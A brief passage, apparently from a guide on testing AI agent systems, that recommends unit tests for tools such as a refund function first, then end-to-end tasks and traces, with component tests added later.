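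These recommendations conflict less if the team separates ordinary code from the model's choices. The contract for `issue_refund` is clear from the first day and a mistake costs money, so its unit tests should come first. The division of work between planner, memory and model may change every week in an early design, so tests of those parts would soon be out of date. A new team could start with full traces, 20 to 50 end-to-end tasks and unit tests for the tools, then add component tests where the traces show repeated failures.
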